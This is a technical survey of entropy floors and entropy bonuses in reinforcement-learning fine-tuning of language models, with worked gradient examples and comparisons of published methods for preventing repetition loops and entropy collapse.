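Two loops with exactly the same words can start at different levels of entropy. *Repetitions are not all alike* shows this with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The researchers prompted each model with the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding, which produced repetition in 82 per cent of cases. They then built a second set of prompts, each containing one of the model's own looping passages twice.

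Both kinds of prompt led the 1.4-billion-parameter model to write the same repeated text. Entropy was low from the start in naturally occurring loops, but in loops the researchers induced by example, it began higher and fell sharply after the second round. An entropy threshold would therefore have caught some loops immediately and others only once they were established. A late warning still has some value during training, since most of an 8,000-token loop comes after the first few rounds, but it is less useful for a loop that lasts only two or three.

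Repetition of meaning is harder to detect than repetition of exact wording. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeated the same ideas before they started to repeat exact sentences. They sorted the sentences into 200 clusters using the model's internal representation of each one. Shortly before a verbatim loop, the text moved back and forth among the same few clusters even though the wording kept changing. The model typically could not solve the problem and kept trying again, with openings such as "But maybe I can try".

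Words like "But" and "Wait" tend to occur at high entropy. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 non-looping ones and found that these words were unusually dense just before repetition began. However, they counted words from a prepared list, which does not measure how uncertain the model was at each occurrence. If the last ten sentences all opened with "Wait", the next "Wait" may be quite predictable. The abrupt drop in entropy when verbatim repetition starts is stronger evidence that the model was less certain beforehand.

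If this account is right, entropy falls below a low threshold only once the model's wording has become fixed, and not during the earlier stage when it repeats the same ideas in different words. An entropy floor might then break the verbatim loop and return the model to paraphrasing, which would improve most measures of repetition without bringing the model any closer to an answer.

### Varied answers that ignore the question

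A model can also repeat itself across prompts even when each answer looks varied on its own. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse and studies it in agents, which are language models that act and receive new observations over several steps. An agent with template collapse writes reasoning that would fit almost any situation. Unlike in the mode collapse seen in the GPT-2 experiments, repeated samples for the same prompt still differ.

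Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning. Information theory splits the overall variety of the reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for the same prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. Suppose a model sees 64 equally common prompts and picks at random from the same eight stock passages for all of them. Then H(Z | X) is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and I(X; Z) is zero. If each prompt had its own eight passages instead, H(Z | X) would still be 2.08 nats, but I(X; Z) would be log 64, or 4.16 nats. Token entropy reflects only H(Z | X), so it could be the same in both cases.

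The researchers estimate the missing part by scoring each piece of reasoning against every prompt in a batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, the model should usually give it the highest probability under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, the correct prompt would rank first 1.56 per cent of the time. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on planning tasks, this measure declined before task success did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high.

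One of their experiments shows how poorly entropy can rank models. They sorted the prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by how much the reward varied between attempts, and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the second most variable quarter solved 19.5 per cent of puzzles, with a reasoning entropy of 1.53 and an estimated dependence on the prompt of 0.93. The model trained on the least variable quarter solved only 11.0 per cent. Its entropy was higher, at 1.87, but its estimated dependence on the prompt was lower, at 0.73.

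Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns a similar reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update. These terms have much the same effect whatever the prompt, so they reduce the differences between answers to different prompts. Varying the strength of either term changed entropy more than it changed how much the answers depended on the prompt. The experiments used a bonus that acts at every entropy level, so the result would apply to an entropy floor only while entropy is below the floor.

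The evidence against using entropy alone is stronger than the evidence for the paper's alternative, a dependence measure. That measure is better than entropy, but not by as much as the paper suggests. Across training runs, its rank correlation with task success was 0.39, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. Correlations that small are closer to no relationship than to the paper's interpretation, which is that higher entropy goes with lower success. In another test, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each prompt raised Sokoban success from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent even though the dependence measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

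### Why a long run is better evidence

A threshold on H_t detects certainty, which has causes other than loops. The length of an unbroken run of near-certain tokens is more informative, because when the text requires particular tokens, as in finishing a word or closing a bracket, entropy usually rises again soon afterward. In a verbatim loop, it stays low for as long as the loop continues.

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model 800 prompts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects and looked for stretches of output in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Stretches of six or more tokens had an average length of between 12 and 14 tokens, depending on the subject. The causes included standard phrases, licence terms, HTML tags and repetition of the prompt.

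A rough calculation shows how much more evidence of a loop a long run gives than a single low-entropy token. Assume that once an ordinary run has reached six tokens, it has the same chance of continuing at each further token. An average length of 13 tokens implies a chance of 0.875, so about one such run in 350 would reach 50 tokens and about one in 280,000 would reach 100. In a loop where token probabilities never drop below the threshold, the run always continues. Growing from six tokens to 50 therefore multiplies the odds of a loop by about 350. A single token below 0.01 nats can only about double them, because half of ordinary tokens are also below that level.

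The real advantage is probably smaller. Under the constant-chance assumption, run lengths should have a standard deviation of about 7.5 tokens, but Wuhrmann and colleagues found between 11 and 15, so long runs are more common than the calculation suggests. Some of them may have been loops. The figures also come from an older model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and near-certain stretches were far more common at lower temperatures. On the genetics prompts, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raised the number of six-token windows in which every token passed the threshold from 1,337 to 8,787, and repetition also increased. In a model whose entropy has collapsed, a run would need to be much longer before it suggested a loop.

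*Nougat* (2023), a model that transcribes academic papers, got stuck in loops on 1.5 per cent of its test pages. To detect these loops, its developers tracked the highest next-token score over a window of many tokens. They did this partly because the model sometimes alternated between two sentences while changing a few words, which an exact-match test would miss.

The length of a low-entropy run cannot distinguish a loop from recitation of a memorised book, because a model reciting a book could also stay near-certain for thousands of tokens. Telling them apart requires comparing the tokens themselves. The loop detector in *ShortOPD* (2026) does this, and uses low surprisal only to refine its estimate of where the loop began.

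## The penalty written out, with a worked example

In its simplest form, an entropy floor subtracts a penalty L from the expected reward J, and training maximises J − L:

L = λ · mean over t of max(0, h − H_t)

The threshold h is the entropy floor, in nats. A position adds to the penalty only when its token entropy is below h, and it adds the shortfall. With h = 0.1, a 0.98/0.02 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.098 nats and a shortfall of 0.002, while a token with probability 1 gives the largest possible shortfall, 0.1. The coefficient λ converts nats of shortfall into units of reward, so the penalty on an output cannot exceed λh.

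The idea predates its use on language models. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) penalised low-entropy predictions in supervised learning to help networks generalise, and discussed putting a threshold on the penalty.

### Per-token and average floors

A floor can also apply to the average entropy of an output or a batch:

L_avg = λ · max(0, h − mean of H_t)

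The two formulas can penalize the same loop very differently. If an output of 1,000 tokens has 900 in a loop, at 0.001 nats each, and 100 very uncertain tokens, at 1.1 nats each, the average is 0.111 nats, so a floor of 0.1 on the average imposes no penalty. Applying the same floor to each token gives a penalty of 0.089λ, close to the maximum of 0.1λ. The per-token penalty is never smaller than the penalty on the average, because a surplus at one position cannot offset a shortfall at another.

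The per-token version has the opposite weakness of penalising good text. Half the tokens in ordinary reasoning from Qwen3-8B have entropy below 0.01 nats, so this text would incur a penalty of at least 0.046λ, about half the penalty on the output that is nine-tenths loop. *PAEC* is a compromise between the two. It averages entropy over positions with unequal weights and penalises the square of the shortfall.

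### Through the distribution or through the reward

A trainer can apply the penalty in two ways. The first is to compute H_t from all the next-token probabilities and differentiate it directly. The second is to subtract a penalty from each output's reward and update the model with the policy gradient. Trainers using the second method often estimate entropy from the sampled tokens alone. *TaylorGAN* (2020) derives the basis for this method, showing that the gradient of sequence entropy has the same form as a REINFORCE update with reward −log π(y), the surprisal of the sampled text.

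Surprisal equals the entropy on average, but it becomes a very noisy estimate once one token dominates. Suppose the likely token has probability 0.999 and a single alternative has 0.001. The entropy is 0.0079 nats. Out of 1,000 draws, about 999 have a surprisal of 0.001, an eighth of the true entropy, and one has a surprisal of 6.9. Nearly all the gradient comes from that one draw. The estimated gradient for the likely token's score has a standard deviation about 32 times its mean, so a trainer would have to average about 1,000 draws at the same position to make the random error as small as the mean.

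Putting surprisal inside the threshold formula also adds a bias. If the token probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.199 nats, which is above a floor of 0.1. But the likely token's surprisal is only 0.051 nats, so 95 per cent of draws would wrongly trigger a penalty.

Summing over the whole vocabulary avoids this noise. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that an exact sum at each position gives an estimate of KL divergence no more variable than one from the sampled tokens, and reports that using exact sums for the gradient made training more stable. The paper does not study entropy, but its argument should carry over, because the entropy at a position equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution.

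As *SCOPE-RL* (2025) explains, a change in the policy affects sequence entropy both by reshaping the distribution at the current position and by changing which contexts the model reaches later. Differentiating H_t directly captures only the first effect. This matters for loops because the token that starts a loop may be quite uncertain, with the low entropy coming afterwards. A penalty in the reward can discourage that token because the penalty lowers the score of the whole output.

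If the trainer computes H_t exactly and subtracts the penalty from the reward as a plain number, the penalty discourages tokens that lead to low-entropy contexts. It doesn't flatten the distribution at the position where the shortfall occurs, because H_t is the same whichever token the model draws there. The complete gradient includes both this reward term and the term from differentiating the penalty directly.

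Under GRPO, a penalty in the reward also cancels out if every answer to a prompt loops equally badly. If every answer is correct, only the penalty distinguishes their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Differentiating the penalty directly avoids both problems, and the rest of this section assumes that approach.

### The entropy gradient

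To see how the penalty changes the model, differentiate H with respect to z_i, the score of token i, at temperature 1. Raising z_i increases the probability of token i and takes probability from every other token in proportion to what it already has:

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_j/∂z_i = −p_i p_j for every other token j

Applying the chain rule to H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j gives

∂H/∂z_i = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) ∂p_j/∂z_i

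The probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero and the "+ 1" drops out. Substituting the derivatives leaves

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i log p_i + p_i Σ_j p_j log p_j = −p_i (log p_i + H)

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the same result and point out that the entropy change switches sign at p_i = exp(−H). Raising a token's score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above that threshold and increases entropy if it is below. For the 0.98/0.02 split, the threshold is 0.907.

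Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) omit the minus sign from the formula in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, and a floor coded that way would push an already confident policy towards certainty. They also argue that raising entropy conflicts with raising reward under GRPO. That is true when the likely token earns more, but when the unlikely token earns more, raising entropy also raises reward.

### A two-token example

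The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. A policy chooses between token A, which continues a loop, and token B, which ends it. Let p be the probability of A and z = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, so z = 0 is an even split and a large z means near-certainty about A. Suppose the reward has a flaw that gives A an advantage of Δ over B. The expected reward is then a constant plus Δp, and its gradient with respect to z is

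Δ p(1 − p)

With two tokens, log p + H simplifies to (1 − p)z, so the entropy gradient is −z p(1 − p). Below the floor, the penalty therefore pushes z down with a force of

λ z p(1 − p)

Above the floor, only the reward acts, and z rises. Below it, the net force is p(1 − p)(Δ − λz), which is zero at z = Δ/λ.

With h = 0.1 nats, the policy reaches the entropy floor at p ≈ 0.98, where z ≈ 3.87. If Δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the reward and the penalty balance at z = 10. The probability of A is then 0.99995 and the entropy is 0.0005 nats, 1/200 of the floor. The penalty is active and appears in the training logs, but it hardly restrains the policy. To hold the floor, λ must be at least 1/3.87, or about 0.26, so that the penalty matches the reward at z = 3.87. Any larger value also leaves the policy at the floor, because the penalty vanishes as soon as entropy rises above 0.1.

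The table shows the same calculation for other floors. The values in its last column hold if a ten-token sentence has begun to repeat, the entropy at every token is exactly at the floor, and any token that departs from the repeated sentence ends the loop.

| Floor h (nats) | Probability of A at the floor | z at the floor | Smallest λ that holds the floor when Δ = 1 | Average further copies of the sentence |
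|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 6.64 | 0.15 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 3.87 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.911 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The weak penalty leaves the policy at z = 10, where the sentence would repeat about 2,200 more times. A higher entropy floor shortens loops but needs a stronger penalty, because each unit of λ pushes less when z is small.

The required λ also depends on how the trainer scales the reward and averages over tokens. With GRPO and groups of eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation raises the average effective gap at the 0.1-nat floor from 1 to about 2.6, so λ must be at least 0.67. If the trainer divides the penalty by the number of tokens but sums the reward gradient over them, an output of 1,000 tokens needs a λ 1,000 times larger.

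If the shortfall is squared, the penalty's gradient shrinks to zero as entropy approaches the floor from below, so the policy always settles somewhat below the floor. In this example, keeping entropy at 0.09 or above would then take a λ of about 12.5.

### Why a collapsed policy recovers slowly

Both forces in the example contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.020 at the floor and 0.000045 at z = 10, about 440 times smaller. Suppose the reward is corrected so that Δ = 0 and the floor is then switched on. If each update moves z in proportion to the force, returning to the 0.1-nat floor takes about 110 times as many updates from z = 10 as from z = 5, whatever the value of λ. Yet those starting points are hard to tell apart from the model's output, since A has a probability of 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.99995 at z = 10.

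The same effect occurs in larger vocabularies. *DEEPO* (2026) shows that the average squared size of the gradient of log π with respect to the scores is 1 − Σ_j p_j², which approaches zero as any one token's probability approaches 1. In the two-token case it is 0.5 for an even split and 0.00009 at z = 10. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a related limit for a policy with a separate score for every token in every context. The gradient of the expected reward can be no larger than twice the policy's entropy, so once entropy has collapsed, even a corrected reward changes the model little. If the trainer estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, recovery also depends on drawing token B, which happens only about once in 22,000 attempts at z = 10.

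Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, conclude that entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse. They argue that spreading the distribution usually requires an unlikely sample. They were studying exploration, and their entropy control method switches off when entropy becomes extremely low.

In the two-token example, the factor p(1 − p) slows the approach to certainty as well as the recovery from it, so the example does not show that collapse is faster than recovery. But a loop can become near-certain without any training, since each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more probable. When a floor first acts on an established loop, z may therefore already be close to 10. The floor is more likely to work in the first few rounds, when the alternatives still have some probability. This is the main reason to have a floor in place from the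 start of training rather than add it once loops appear.

AdamW's rescaling may speed up recovery, but it applies to each parameter rather than each token, so stronger gradients from elsewhere in the batch can still outweigh the correction.

An average floor has a further weakness. When the average entropy falls below the floor, the same formula gives a penalty force at every position proportional to z p(1 − p), which peaks at p ≈ 0.82 and is about 490 times stronger there than at z = 10. Training can therefore restore the average most easily by adding randomness at positions that were already somewhat uncertain, which leaves the loop almost unchanged.

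### Practical choices

The threshold can be a fixed number or depend on the model. *PAEC* sets it to a fraction of the average entropy over the first four updates. Shen specified a range of 0.15 to 0.24 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.35 to 0.62 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Both methods use averages and are meant to preserve exploration, so none of these values transfers directly to a per-token floor for preventing loops.

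*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a quantile instead, for example marking the highest-entropy 10 per cent of tokens in each answer, so that the rule stays active as the policy grows more confident. A quantile is a sensible way to choose positions, but it can't serve as a floor, because some tokens are always in the bottom 10 per cent, however high their entropy, and a penalty on them would never switch off.

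The coefficients in these exploration methods are much smaller than those in the example. Shen kept the coefficient for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B between 0.0006 and 0.009. Even at 0.009, a 0.1-nat floor would hold only where the reward gap is below about 0.035, before any rescaling by GRPO. That may be enough at most positions, where the choice of one token barely affects the final score, but not where a loop receives a substantial reward.

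Entropy depends on the sampling temperature, which Wang, Yu and colleagues include when they compute token entropy. A two-token distribution with 0.1 nats at a temperature of 1 has only 0.012 nats at 0.6. Top-p sampling can remove the remaining uncertainty altogether. In its tests, *PAEC* used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. If one token has a probability of 0.98, it is the only member of that set. A model trained to stay exactly at a floor of 0.1 nats would then choose that token every time, and the floor would not stop a loop.

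The trainer must also decide which tokens to include in the entropy sum. A full sum takes a lot of memory because Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 151,643 tokens, so *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) estimates entropy from only the 500 highest scores. A full sum also lets the policy meet the floor by giving a little probability to nonsense tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.9945 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.1 nats, even though no alternative is a plausible continuation. Shen reduces this problem by dropping the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

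Cutting too many tokens from the entropy sum makes the penalty useless against loops. *PAEC* computes entropy over the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.85. When a single token exceeds 0.85, the set contains only that token, so its rescaled probability is 1 and the measured entropy and its gradient are both zero. *PAEC*, the closest published method to an entropy floor, therefore has no direct effect on an established loop. This doesn't matter for its own purpose, which is to maintain exploration at positions where several continuations are plausible. A floor against loops should always keep at least the two most likely tokens in the sum.

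Finally, some tokens need an exemption from the floor, including word endings, closing brackets and the end token once an answer is complete. At a floor of 0.1 nats, with one alternative to stopping, the model would continue past a finished answer about 2 per cent of the time. *PAEC* weights positions by how closely the leading candidates compete, and it blocks gradients from flowing through the weights. Otherwise, training could raise the weighted average entropy by shifting weight towards uncertain positions, without changing the entropy at any position.

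An entropy floor meant to prevent loops would need nearly the opposite weighting. It would have to select positions where the model is almost certain and the text repeats an earlier passage, except where the repetition is deliberate.

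## Published methods that hold entropy above a level

Several research teams have devised rules to keep entropy from falling too far. These rules adjust the strength of an entropy bonus, penalise entropy below a minimum, or alter the scores used in the training update. The teams all wanted to preserve exploration, so their results mainly show whether entropy stays above the minimum and what happens to accuracy, and any evidence about loops is incidental.

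### The constraint in Soft Actor-Critic

The best-known forerunner is Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm for controlling robots that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It maximises reward subject to a minimum entropy, a problem that *Entropy Regularizing Activation* states as

maximise J(π) subject to E_s[ H(π(· | s)) ] ≥ H_0

where s is the robot's current situation, π(· | s) is its distribution over possible actions and H_0 is the minimum. The expectation is over situations, so this is an average floor. A robot may act with near-certainty in one situation if it is uncertain enough in others.

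To enforce the minimum, the algorithm adds an entropy bonus with a coefficient α and adjusts α as training proceeds. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

α ← max(0, α − η(H − H_0))

where H is the current average entropy and η is a step size. The coefficient rises while entropy is below the minimum and falls while it is above. In the two-token example from the previous section, the coefficient would keep growing until it reached about 0.26, where it balances the reward exactly at the floor. The trainer chooses only the level, and the algorithm finds the strength.

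The drawback is that the coefficient adjusts late. It grows for as long as entropy stays too low, so after a slow recovery the bonus may be far stronger than necessary. The bonus then keeps pushing entropy up until the coefficient comes down, so entropy can overshoot the floor.

The entropy levels used in robotics do not apply to text. Robot actions are continuous quantities, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, while token entropy cannot go below zero. In the Soft Actor-Critic experiments in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, the usual minimum was −0.5 nats for each quantity the robot controls, which is the entropy of an action spread evenly over 30 per cent of its range. For a simulated humanoid with 24 such quantities, the minimum was −12 nats.

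### A bonus that switches off

The simplest adaptation to language models is an entropy bonus that applies only while entropy is below a target. Jujie He and colleagues used this kind of bonus to train Skywork Open Reasoner 1, a 2025 reasoning model, and Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* tested a version inspired by theirs.

Such a bonus is equivalent to an average floor. Below the target, a bonus of λ times the average entropy has the same gradient as the penalty L_avg in the previous section. Above the target, both gradients are zero.

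The Nvidia team compared four ways of training a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters: plain GRPO, GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, and GRPO with the switched bonus. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The other three setups all reduced the drop, but the team published only training curves for this comparison, not final scores. They also found that sampling at a higher temperature delayed entropy collapse but didn't prevent it.

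The team combined the higher clipping limit with the KL penalty in their final training run. They left out the switched bonus, though it was the most flexible option, because its target needed careful calibration and added another sensitive setting.

The minimum is difficult to set because a sensible value depends on the model, the sampling temperature and which tokens are averaged. Shen's minimum for one model was more than twice the minimum for another of the same size. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* uses a minimum of 0.45 nats, but averages only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each answer. If the other tokens have zero entropy, an answer exactly at that minimum averages 0.09 nats over all its tokens. A minimum copied from another setup could therefore be too low to ever trigger the bonus, or so high that the bonus is always active, like an ordinary entropy bonus.

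### A coefficient with limits

Shen combines a self-adjusting coefficient with both a lower and an upper entropy limit, in a method called AEnt. After each training step, the coefficient λ changes as follows:

- if H < H_low, λ increases by β(H_low − H)
- if H > H_high, λ decreases by β(H − H_high)
- otherwise λ stays the same.

Here β sets the speed of adjustment. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, β and the starting value of λ were both 0.002. If entropy fell to 0.05 nats, 0.1 below the lower limit, λ would rise by 0.0002 per step and take 35 steps to reach its maximum of 0.009. That may be too slow to prevent a sudden collapse, since entropy in Xu, Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run dropped sharply within 50 steps. AEnt is also not strictly a floor, because λ has a minimum of 0.0006 and some bonus remains however high entropy gets.

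AEnt also leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy sum. To justify this, Shen derives an upper limit on how much reward an ordinary bonus can cost. The limit includes the term

λ(T log V − log N)

where T is the maximum length of an answer, V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of equally good best answers. The term grows with length and vocabulary, and shrinks as more answers become acceptable. It explains why a bonus that works for a robot or a board game may fail for a language model. As a numerical guarantee it is too loose to be useful. With λ = 0.002, 3,072 tokens and Qwen's vocabulary of about 151,643, the first part alone comes to 73, when the reward for a correct answer is 1.

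Shen illustrates the argument with an artificial task with 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 of them earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2 and the rest earn nothing. An ordinary bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 best actions, but not when there were five or fewer. A bonus over a reduced set of actions helped in those harder cases too. This result supports a much more drastic cut than the one Shen applied to language models. The reduced set contained at most 2 per cent of the actions, whereas the language-model experiments kept 67 or 75 per cent of the vocabulary. Dropping a third of Qwen's tokens lowers the highest possible entropy only from 11.93 to 11.53 nats.

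The language models were trained on mathematics problems, and Shen tested them on six problem sets. The figures below are unweighted averages of the six published scores.

| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO with a fixed bonus (%) | AEnt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

The improvements are consistent but modest. For the two smaller models, Shen reported scores from each model's checkpoint with the highest average test score, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it is.

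The 7-billion-parameter run weakens the case that the lower limit is responsible for AEnt's gains. Its lower limit was zero, and entropy can't fall below zero, so the coefficient could only stay the same or decrease. AEnt still gained nearly 3 points over GRPO, at least as much as in the runs with a working lower limit. Shen's comparison of the adjustable coefficient with a constant one also weakens the case. Test scores were similar, and the main difference was that the constant coefficient led to longer answers.

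### A penalty below a bound

*PAEC* is the closest match to an entropy floor because it contains an explicit one-sided penalty. To decide which positions count, it scores each one using only the likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of 0.85:

s = H′ / log n + 0.3 · 2σ(−g)

where H′ is the entropy of those tokens after rescaling, n is the number of them, g is the difference in log-probability between the top two, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two tokens remain, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy part is 0.97 and the competition part is 0.24, for a total of 1.21. A position where one token dominates scores 0.

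The score determines a weight between 0 and 1:

m = σ(12(s − τ))

The threshold τ is the 80th percentile of the scores in that answer. A position exactly at the threshold has a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 0.25 higher has a weight of 0.95 and one that scores 0.25 lower has a weight of 0.05. The weighted average of H′ over a batch of answers, written H̄, is the quantity that the method tries to hold up. Training maximises

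J_GRPO + 0.0008 H̄ − 0.004 [max(0, H_low − H̄)]²

where J_GRPO is the ordinary training objective and H_low is a fixed fraction of the value of H̄ early in training. The paper does not give the fraction, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce.

The middle term is an entropy bonus that is always active. Its gradient with respect to H̄ has a constant size of 0.0008, while the penalty's is 0.008 times the shortfall, so the bonus outweighs the penalty until H̄ falls 0.1 nats below the bound. At a shortfall of 0.02 nats, the penalty's gradient is only a fifth of the bonus's. In practice, *PAEC* is a selective bonus that becomes stronger when entropy is low.

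The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 720 updates on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. They tested it on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and two other sets of problems. Accuracy is the share of individual answers that were correct. For the majority vote, they sampled between 8 and 32 answers to each problem and took the most common final answer.

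| Training run in *PAEC* | Majority vote (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| GRPO with an equal bonus at every position | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| *PAEC* without the one-sided penalty | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| *PAEC* without position weights | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Full *PAEC* | 41.6 | 32.7 |

Adding the one-sided penalty to the rest of the method raised the majority-vote score by 2.8 points and accuracy by 1.5 points, which is the most direct evidence here of what such a penalty contributes. Entropy kept falling to a very low level under plain GRPO but levelled off at a moderate level under the full method.

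However, the gain comes from a small number of problems. Each AIME test has only 30, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The 2.8-point improvement in the majority vote comes from solving three more AIME problems and 20 more of the 500 problems in another test. The paper gives no error margins. It also lists majority-vote scores of 9.5 and 9.8 per cent for two rival methods on the 2026 AIME, which are impossible on a 30-problem test. These scores barely affect the averages, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences. The nearest competitor, a method called Adaptive Entropy Regularization that also anchors its target to the model's initial entropy, was 0.3 points behind on accuracy.

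The pattern held for two larger models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote score was 75.2 per cent with *PAEC* and 71.9 with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker at mathematics, it was 10.9 with *PAEC* and 7.9 with GRPO. A uniform bonus did slightly worse than GRPO on both models.

Which positions gain entropy also seems to matter. When the researchers lowered the threshold τ from the 80th to the 30th percentile, giving many more positions substantial weight, the small model's majority-vote score fell from 41.6 to 36.6 per cent, only about a point better than GRPO. A floor that applies to every token would act on even more positions, though for a different purpose.

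If an answer consists mostly of a loop, the position weights could make the model more random everywhere except in the loop. A token with a probability above 0.85 has a score of 0. If such tokens fill more than 80 per cent of an answer, the threshold τ also falls to 0, and each of them receives a weight of 0.5. They then lower the weighted average and can trigger the penalty. But the penalty has no gradient at those positions, so it can change only the other positions.

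This follows from the formulas, but the paper does not test it. The average weight rose from about 0.32 to 0.45 during training, which is consistent with the thresholds drifting towards zero as the model became more certain.

### A minimum built into the output

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* transforms the model's outputs so that the entropy of the resulting distribution stays above a minimum, so the training objective needs no entropy term. For robots, the transformation widens the distribution over actions whenever it would otherwise be too narrow. For image classifiers, it adjusts the scores of the possible labels.

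The image version sets a strict entropy floor on every prediction. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photo collection with a minimum entropy of 1.2 nats, equivalent to about 3.3 equally likely labels. Accuracy rose from 74.75 to 75.44 per cent without data augmentation and from 76.93 to 77.30 per cent with it. Each score has a reported margin of nearly 0.4 points, so the first gain is almost twice the margin and the second is about equal to it.

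That result is weak evidence about text, because a classifier's accuracy depends only on its top-ranked label, whereas a language model usually samples. With a floor of 1.2 nats at every token and a vocabulary of 151,643, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 would pick a token other than the most likely one at least once every 13 tokens on average. The researchers rejected a floor on every token because they expected it to corrupt whole answers. Their expectation is plausible, but they did not test it on a language model.

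In their robot experiments, the researchers compared a minimum on entropy in every situation with a minimum on average entropy. The two performed about equally well on four simulated walking and running tasks, and both beat Soft Actor-Critic. The researchers suggest that the choice makes little difference because these tasks reward exploration and don't require much precision. Writing requires more, since one wrong token can spoil a word, a formula or a line of code.

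For language models, the method tracks the average entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each answer. The model generates its answers normally. Before computing the update, the trainer multiplies all the model's scores by 2 if this average is below a lower limit and the answer has a positive advantage. If the average is above an upper limit, the trainer divides the scores by 2.

Doubling the scores raises entropy even though it sharpens the distribution, because the sharper distribution is used only during the update. There, it makes a successful answer reinforce likely tokens less and unlikely tokens more. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2. Doubling the scores changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. If the successful answer contained A, the update raises A's score by 0.06 times the advantage instead of 0.2 times. If it contained B,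 the update raises B's score by 0.94 times the advantage instead of 0.8 times.

These figures apply if the trainer also halves the advantage, as the theory requires. The researchers left that step out of their code because it made no difference to performance, so the actual pushes were twice as large.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 600 steps with a lower limit on entropy of 0.45 nats, then for 500 steps with a limit of 0.2. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 50.2 per cent, compared with 45.7 for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average was 34.0 per cent, compared with 29.8. The abstract reports a 37.4 per cent improvement on the 2025 AIME, but this is relative; the scores were 16.9 and 12.3 per cent.

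The method mostly worked as intended. In one run, the share of answers below the lower limit stayed between 0 and 6 per cent. The paper also includes a proof that entropy stays above some positive level, but the proof assumes that the entropy of the most uncertain tokens already has a positive minimum at some point in training, and that each update reduces entropy by only a limited amount. The floor is therefore better treated as an experimental finding than as a guarantee.

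Keeping entropy from rising too far was just as important. When the researchers removed the upper limit, entropy exploded within a few steps and training collapsed, even though the rule raised entropy only for answers below 0.45 nats. A rule with only a lower limit can apparently overshoot badly if its corrections are strong enough. The later stage of the main run had a lower limit of 0.2 nats and no upper limit, yet it did not have this problem, so the risk seems to depend on where the lower limit is set or when the rule starts.

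The method can miss loops because it ignores the least uncertain four-fifths of the tokens in every answer. The researchers found that these tokens had almost no entropy throughout training. An answer of 5,000 tokens could contain a 4,000-token loop and still satisfy the minimum. Even if the rule did apply to a loop, it would mainly keep training from strengthening it. For a looping token with a probability of 0.99995, doubling the scores cuts the push on its score from 0.00005 times the advantage to almost nothing, but the existing loop remains.

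### The methods compared

The table covers the four methods for language models. The accuracy figures come from different models, training data and tests, so they don't show which method is best.

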